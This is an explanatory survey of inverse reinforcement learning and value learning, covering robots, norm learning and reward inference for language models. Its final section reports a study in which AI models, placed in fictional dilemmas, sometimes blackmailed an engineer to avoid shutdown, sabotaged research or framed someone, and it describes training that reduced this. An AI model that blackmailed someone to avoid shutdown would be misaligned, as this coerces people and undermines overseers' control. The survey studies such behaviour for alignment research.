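The robot may not know whether someone is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the danger with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on grass. Unlike in the lawn example, the grass and the pavement are equally good routes. If grass is allowed, a performer uses each route half the time, but a teacher always takes the grass to show this. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

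Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is banned, then sees someone take the pavement once. If it assumes the person is a performer, the probability of a ban rises to 1/(1 + ½), or 67%. If it assumes the person is a teacher, the probability rises to 100%, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Mistaking a performer for a teacher is therefore the worse error, since it leaves the robot certain of a ban that may not exist. A robot that mistakes a teacher for a performer is less sure of the ban than it should be, but five walks on the pavement would bring it to 97%.

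Milli and Dragan prove that expecting a performer is the safer mistake in any game where the two players share a score. Write U(person, robot) for that score, where the second word says what kind of person the robot expects. Then

U(teacher, teacher) ≥ U(teacher, performer) ≥ U(performer, performer) ≥ U(performer, teacher)

The first and third steps hold because the robot on the left has the best response to its human, who is a teacher in the first step and a performer in the third. The second step holds because teaching, by definition, does at least as well as performing when the robot expects a performer. This step could fail if the person teaches badly.

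They then used data from 60 real people, whom Ho and colleagues had recruited online for an earlier experiment. Each person moved through grids with tiles in three colours. Each colour could be either safe or carry a two-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some people earned money only for their own points. Others also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch their demonstration, and this second group tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

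The robot that expected performers inferred the reward more accurately with both groups, although its advantage with the teachers was not significant. One reason may be that people who mean to teach don't always do it. The performer model described 30% of the teaching group better than the teacher model did. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teachers fell to 90% but still exceeded the other robot's, so the mixture can't be the whole explanation.

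The teacher model also predicted the teaching group's moves better than the performer model did, another case in which better predictions didn't lead to better inferences about what people want. The test favoured the literal reading in one way, because none of the eight candidate rewards gave points for stepping on a coloured tile. With a wider choice of rewards, a robot that read the moves literally might have inferred that people want to walk in circles.

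### Putting weights on named values

Most IRL methods don't identify which human values a reward represents. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values. Their method first learns what each value means in practice from pairs of trajectories, each rated for how much better one trajectory serves that value than the other. It then applies maximum entropy IRL to each agent's behaviour to learn how much weight the agent gives each value.

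In their example, a route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway. Someone who looked only at the choice might think the driver cared more about sustainability than efficiency.

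One test used a simulated fire in a tall building, where firefighters weighed professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at any risk). The method recovered every weight to within about 0.002, using 10,000 comparisons for each value and the firefighters' behaviour. The other test used a map of 714 road segments based on Shanghai. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes exactly, but some of the weights were wrong, as the table shows for two drivers.

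| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driver, true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| First driver, learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Second driver, true weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Second driver, learned weights | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Routes that save fuel on this map also tend to save time, so several sets of weights lead to the same choices. The true weights count time twice as heavily as comfort, but the learned ones count them about equally. This difference would matter if the first driver bought a car that used no fuel.

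None of the data came from real people. The ratings came from the true reward functions, and the algorithm used each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its behaviour. The method also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say may not hold in a multicultural society. They have tried a similar method on real data about single decisions, but not yet on real data about sequences of decisions.

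### Learning the rules of a group

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes a learner that infers norms directly. The learner assumes that the agents around it have different desires but follow the same norms, so when an agent seems to act against its own interest, the learner treats this as evidence of a norm. A norm can be a prohibition, such as not picking apples on someone else's land, or an obligation, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. A norm can also apply to only one role, so a gardener, for example, could be allowed to walk on the lawn.

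For each candidate norm ν, the learner updates its belief by

P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) × P(ν)

The learner computes the probability of the actions with the Boltzmann formula, using action values that include a penalty for breaking ν. It treats each norm as if it were the only one in force, because comparing every possible set of norms would take far too long.

The test took place in a simulated orchard, where apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. It had 68 candidate norms, and the agents followed five of them. It accepted any norm to which it assigned a probability of at least 95%. Averaged over 13 runs, it accepted 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true, which is roughly four true norms and nine false ones per run. The learner was still much faster than earlier methods that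 learn norms by trial and error, which need millions of steps.

Some false norms prohibited things that never happened. The learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, although the river never got that dirty because the agents kept cleaning it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these norms "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions", and the back garden that nobody happened to enter is a similar case. Other false norms overlapped with true ones, since an agent that cleans the river at 30% pollution also seems to follow a rule to clean it at 40%. After 75 steps, 47% of the accepted norms were true, and that share fell with more observation.

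The learner also missed a true norm that was hard to follow. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples but often couldn't catch up with the cleaner. After 300 steps, the learner gave this norm a probability of only about 40%, because it treated the farmer's failures to pay as evidence against the norm. People often fail to fulfil many of their duties, so a learner that watches only what they do may miss some of the most important ones.

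In another experiment, three learners began with little belief in any norm and came to agree on a set by watching one another. Many of these norms served no purpose, whereas the five original norms raised the total reward and kept the apple fields productive. An observer who finds a norm that everyone follows therefore still has to check whether it does any good. These agents were also simulated, and their designers had given them a motive to comply with whatever norms they believed in.

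### Whether there is a utility function to learn

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to treating preferences as the basic material of human values, which it calls the preferentist approach. Supporters of this approach acknowledge that preferences conflict between people, can be antisocial, change over time and are hard to infer from behaviour. The paper argues that solving these problems requires giving up the idea that preferences are basic.

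*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Suppose someone can't decide between a job near their ageing parents and a job abroad. An extra £100 a year for one of the jobs probably wouldn't settle the matter, as it would if the two were exactly equal in value. The Boltzmann model can't represent this. Unless we attribute the indecision to noise, the model implies that the jobs are almost equal in value and that the £100 should make a difference.

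The best technical reply is to keep several objectives separate. A system can discard any option that is worse than another on every objective and leave the rest unranked. Spizzirri agrees that this is an improvement, but answers that the system must still choose one option. It then has to apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking a person about every decision is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

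That is a serious problem for moderating millions of online posts, which is Spizzirri's example. It is less serious for a household robot, which could leave the choice between two jobs to the person it affects. Hard constraints also help a little, because a system can obey a ban without deciding what breaking it would be worth, but they don't help when two bans conflict.

A different objection is that what people do is not what they ought to do. Spizzirri appeals to David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies a moral conclusion by itself. A person's choice looks the same whether they are acting on a deep commitment or a whim, following the crowd, misunderstanding the options or trying to influence the machine.

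Designers could assume a moral framework and use behaviour only to fill in the details, as cooperative IRL does by assuming that the person's reward is what counts. Spizzirri says this only moves the gap, since the framework is itself a moral commitment. That is correct, and it agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour can't separate what people want from their mistakes. But some moral assumptions are much safer than others. Few people would object to a robot that assumed its owner would rather not be in pain. Spizzirri's objection is stronger where people disagree about the framework, as they do about how to divide scarce medical care.

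Spizzirri's last objection is that the meaning of values changes as machines change the world. Designers might teach an assistant to get consent, defined as explicit approval, before doing anything important. Years later, people may approve whatever it suggests because they have come to trust it, and explicit approval no longer shows that they chose freely. Spizzirri agrees that the system should keep learning, and directs the argument only at closed specifications, which stop changing in response to what they govern. These may be good enough for a limited tool that people supervise.

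Cooperative IRL is only partly open in this sense. The robot can go on learning about θ, but θ never changes, and in the office-supplies game the robot learns nothing more once it starts work. Spizzirri also argues that the known remedies for these objections undermine one another, but accepts that this doesn't rule out a closed specification that works. Spizzirri says it is still an empirical question whether anyone can build an open specification that works.

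### What a small error can cost

Even if people have a utility function, a machine will probably learn it slightly wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a powerful machine optimises this slightly wrong function. They call the machine's values catastrophic if, as the machine's power grows without limit, the expected value to humans falls to the lowest possible level, whatever method of optimisation the machine uses.

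In their simplest example, a machine controls two railway switches.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The machine is right about three of the four settings, but it chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong value is enough for a catastrophe if the world has finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so to rule out a catastrophe, a test would have to guarantee that the machine was right about all of them. If people regard some states as perfect, and their values take at least three levels, a catastrophe requires the machine to be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 100 perfect settings, that means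 at least 101 errors.

In a continuous world, limiting the share of points where the learned values are wrong cannot guarantee good behavior, however strict the limit. The learned values could match the true ones everywhere except for a very narrow spike at the worst point, and a machine that maximizes them would still head for that point.

Their result about trade-offs is closest to the errors in the Shanghai test. It concerns a machine whose objective includes all the right things but weights them wrongly. Suppose a restaurant's owners value customer satisfaction twice as much as the number of meals, and the machine's weights are reversed. Let both quantities run from 0 to 1. If they can add up to at most 1, the owners would choose full satisfaction, worth 2 to them, but the machine chooses the most meals, worth 1 to them. If instead their squares can add up to at most 1, both would choose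 a mixture, and the machine's choice gives the owners 80% of the best possible value. The same error loses half the value in the first case and a fifth in the second because the available options differ.

Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, for every outcome where improving one thing means giving up another, there is a wrong weighting that leads the machine to it. In the restaurant, one such outcome is serving as many meals as possible, regardless of whether anyone enjoys them. "Weighting" here covers both fixed weights and trade-offs that vary with how much of each thing there is.

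These theorems show that catastrophic values exist, but they don't show that a machine is likely to learn them. As Cross and colleagues say, estimating that likelihood would require knowing which wrong values training tends to produce, and a narrow spike at the worst point doesn't look like a natural mistake. Wrong trade-offs seem much more likely, since the Shanghai test produced some even with perfect data.

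Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard a machine optimises, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the options it rates in the top few per cent. Suppose a machine controls ten switches and gives the highest rating to a setting that causes a crash. It would choose the crash if it always took its highest-rated option, but only about 1% of the time if it picked at random from its top tenth, about 102 settings. That is still far too often for a railway, and the machine would usually miss the best setting as well.

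## Learning from human demonstrations in language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by imitating text that people wrote. An observer can treat each piece of text as a demonstration and try to infer its writer's goals.

### Text as a series of actions

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as an MDP. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. In their example, adding "is" to the state "The color of the sky" always produces "The color of the sky is". A robot may have to estimate what its actions will do, but a language model's next state is certain once it picks a token. The reward is the only part of the MDP that is missing, because no rule measures how helpful an answer is.

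Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect good answers to a range of questions and train the model to give each next token in those answers as high a probability as possible. This is behaviour cloning, so one mistake can lead to more. Sun and van der Schaar cite a proof that if a cloned model picks the wrong token with probability ε on text like the demonstrator's, the expected number of mistakes in an answer of T tokens can grow in proportion to T²ε. With T = 200 and ε = 0.0001, that is about 4 mistakes. If the model were instead trained on its own text, with an expert correcting every token, the number would grow only in proportion to Tε, which is 0.02 here.

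IRL replaces that expert with a reward inferred from the original answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a model with a reward can depart from the demonstrations when another answer would serve their purpose better. After training, the reward can also rank several drafts so that a chatbot shows only the best.

Many rewards for language models come from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer, and developers fit a reward r to their choices:

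P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a kind of IRL, and they point out that people find it easier to choose between answers than to write good ones. But developers who already have written answers would like to learn a reward from them too.

### From answers to a reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, treat a whole answer y to a question x as a single action. They look for a reward r whose best policy makes the human answers as likely as possible. The best policy is the one that maximises

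E[r(x,y)] − (1/β) × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and KL is the KL divergence of the new model from it. The second term stops the new model from drifting too far. The solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(β r(x,y))

which is the Boltzmann formula for whole answers, with a head start for those the old model already favoured. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a question and its human answer from the data, and have the current model write its own answer.
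2. Adjust the reward so that the human answer scores higher and the model's answer scores lower.
3. After many such adjustments, train the model to earn more of the new reward while staying close to the frozen copy.
4. Have the new model write fresh answers, and repeat.

As in the example with two bridges, the two adjustments cancel where the model already does what the demonstrator did.

Suppose the starting model gives each of three possible answers to a question equally often, and the data contain only the third. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gives the third answer every time. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the IRL policy gives it with probability exp(βR) / (2 + exp(βR)). For β = 1 and R = 2, this is 79%, which leaves about 11% for each of the others. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that the IRL policy stays closer to the starting model, because that model already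 contains useful information.

The difference comes entirely from the limit on the reward. Without it, a higher reward for the third answer would always fit the data better, and the IRL policy would also approach 100%. More generally, the solution above implies that

r(x,y) = (1/β) ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a number that depends only on x

so every policy corresponds to some reward. An algorithm that could choose any reward and fitted it perfectly would produce the same model as copying the answers. Any benefit of IRL therefore has to come from restrictions on the reward or from the way the training runs.

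Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does seem to help in practice. Li and colleagues trained small Pythia models on only the preferred answers from a set of human comparisons. On new questions, the fine-tuned model gave the rejected answers a higher probability than the preferred ones. Two models trained with IRL did the reverse, although they were also trained without rejected answers.

Li and colleagues also tested a version that needs less compute and has no separate reward model on Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model. Its average score on six standard tests rose from 59.48 to 61.03. But self-play fine-tuning, an earlier method that also contrasts human answers with the model's own, reached 61.02. Li and colleagues show that self-play fine-tuning is a special case of their method.

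### Training on the inferred reward

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work token by token. They train a policy π and a value function v together to minimise, over the tokens of the human answers,

−ln π(a|s) + λ (ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ v(s′))²

where s′ is the text after adding token a. With λ = 0, this is supervised fine-tuning. Apart from scale, the expression in brackets is Cao and colleagues' formula for a reward that fits the policy, so the second term favours policies that small rewards can explain.

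Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to fine-tune T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters to summarise news and solve school maths problems. They also tested a PaLM 2 model on summaries, maths and English-to-German translation. IRL matched or slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning and produced more varied answers. Training a model on text it had generated itself increased variety but barely improved accuracy. One reason is that a model can't undo a token it has written, so it has fewer chances than a robot to learn how to recover from mistakes.

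Wulfmeier and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with standard measures of quality. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths, while the equivalent scores from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero. Maths may be harder because its score depends only on the final number in the answer.

A later method, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), did much better on maths. It trains a critic, a second model that learns to separate good reasoning from bad. If all the expert's reasoning counted as good and all the model's as bad, the critic could succeed just by recognising the expert's style. The method therefore also counts the model's reasoning as good when it reaches the expert's answer, and adds corrupted copies of the expert's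 reasoning to the bad examples.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning on the same human solutions. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and question set, but only when counting the best of three versions of the reward for each combination. One version scored only 38.4% on the same maths problems. Comparing final answers also requires questions with a clear right answer, and questions about values often don't have one.

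*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) aims for a reward that people can inspect, so it bases the reward on only eight features of an answer. These cover the answer's length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to use these features to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. The more an answer looks like a demonstration to the classifier, the higher its reward.

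Despite the title, GPT-5.1 rather than people wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. After fine-tuning on them, a Qwen model with three billion parameters beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%, whereas training on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%. With a Gemma model, the plain average did better (75.9%) than the inferred reward (61.8%). The judge was also a language model, so some of these gains may reflect its bias toward certain styles.

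Inspecting the reward helped to explain a failure. When Wiliński and colleagues fixed the reward before training, the Qwen model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and it won only 58.1% of comparisons. The classifier's weights showed that longer answers tended to earn a higher reward, although the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. Updating the classifier during training kept answers to about 650 tokens. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well.

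### Recovering a known reward

Good results don't prove that an inferred reward matches the demonstrator's, and nobody has a record of the reward behind a human answer. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) therefore created demonstrators whose reward they knew. They trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to infer this reward from pairs of texts by looking for a reward function that scored the trained model's non-toxic text above the untrained model's toxic text.

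The inferred rewards correctly classified 84% of test sentences for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to train new models. At the smaller size, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the true reward. At the larger size, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% after training on the true reward.

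Sorting sentences into two groups is easier than recovering a reward. In a toy version of the test, with sentences such as "The neighbour is pleasant", the inferred reward correctly classified 90% of the non-toxic sentences, but its Kendall rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. If there were no ties, the two rewards would agree on the order of 70% of sentence pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

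The researchers had also labelled the examples as toxic or non-toxic beforehand, so the algorithm only had to learn the difference between the two groups. An auditor looking for a model's unknown goal wouldn't have those labels.

Even with this help, the examples didn't determine a single reward. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards for the smaller model that performed about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. They regard this as a strength, because different rewards may reflect different human preferences. But this experiment had only one true reward, so the differences show how much the examples left undetermined.

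In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian IRL to track this uncertainty. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from a text, and infer a probability distribution over the weights. They divide the examples into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

After the first round, training a model on the average reward produced broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words but made little sense. From the second round on, training on the average reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one. The observer's uncertainty increased with distance from the training examples, which would show an auditor where not to trust the result. In a separate test on helpfulness, the inferred reward ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, whether the model had one billion parameters or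 eight billion.

Bou and colleagues take the narrowing of the posterior as evidence that they are reducing the ambiguity, but this is true only within their assumptions. They treat each text as a single action whose reward doesn't depend on the prompt, so potential shaping can't arise in their model. A posterior can also become very narrow around the wrong reward if the features leave out something important.

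### Examples with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far examples of good behaviour carry over to new situations, though they did not infer a reward. In 2025, Anthropic researchers had tested AI models in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various kinds of text, then measured how often it used blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

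| Training text | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the training examples that resembled the test, the assistant had a strong goal and could have achieved it unethically, but didn't. To obtain the reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to be open about its doubts, and removed these instructions before training. In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it with them.

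Training on cases similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training set was much smaller and least similar to the test.

Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AI systems. These cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

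These results give some evidence that examples of behaviour don't fully determine the values behind them. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone in thousands of similar stories might respect people's privacy, defer to whoever is in charge, or refuse whenever a story looks like a trap. A model of any of these three kinds would do well on the test, but they could behave differently in the audits. An explanation of each refusal helps to distinguish between these possibilities.

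Examples without reasoning lowered the rate on the test itself only from 22% to 15%, which suggests that the model hadn't fully learned even the behaviour they showed. Underdetermination doesn't explain why the drop was so small, because any set of values that fitted the examples should have led to good behaviour in similar cases.

Kutasov and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, and treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In support, they found that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Stories about well-behaved AI systems may work by changing what the model expects an AI to do. This explanation is compatible with underdetermination, because a prior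 matters most where the examples leave several possibilities open.

The quality and variety of the data may also matter more than whether the data includes reasons. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the assistant still gave ethical advice. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary training conversations. Misbehaviour then fell faster during reinforcement learning, although the additions included no reasons and the model never needed the tools.

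Written reasons are also part of the demonstration. The model learns to produce them token by token, like the rest of the answer, so an answer with reasons may just be a more detailed example. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference, though it could still be due to their content.

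A sharper test would be to train two models on the same refusals but with different reasons, such as respect for privacy for one and obedience to the company for the other. Researchers could then place both models in a scenario where the company orders them to reveal someone's secrets. If one refused and the other complied, the difference would have to come from the reasons, because both models were trained on the same actions.
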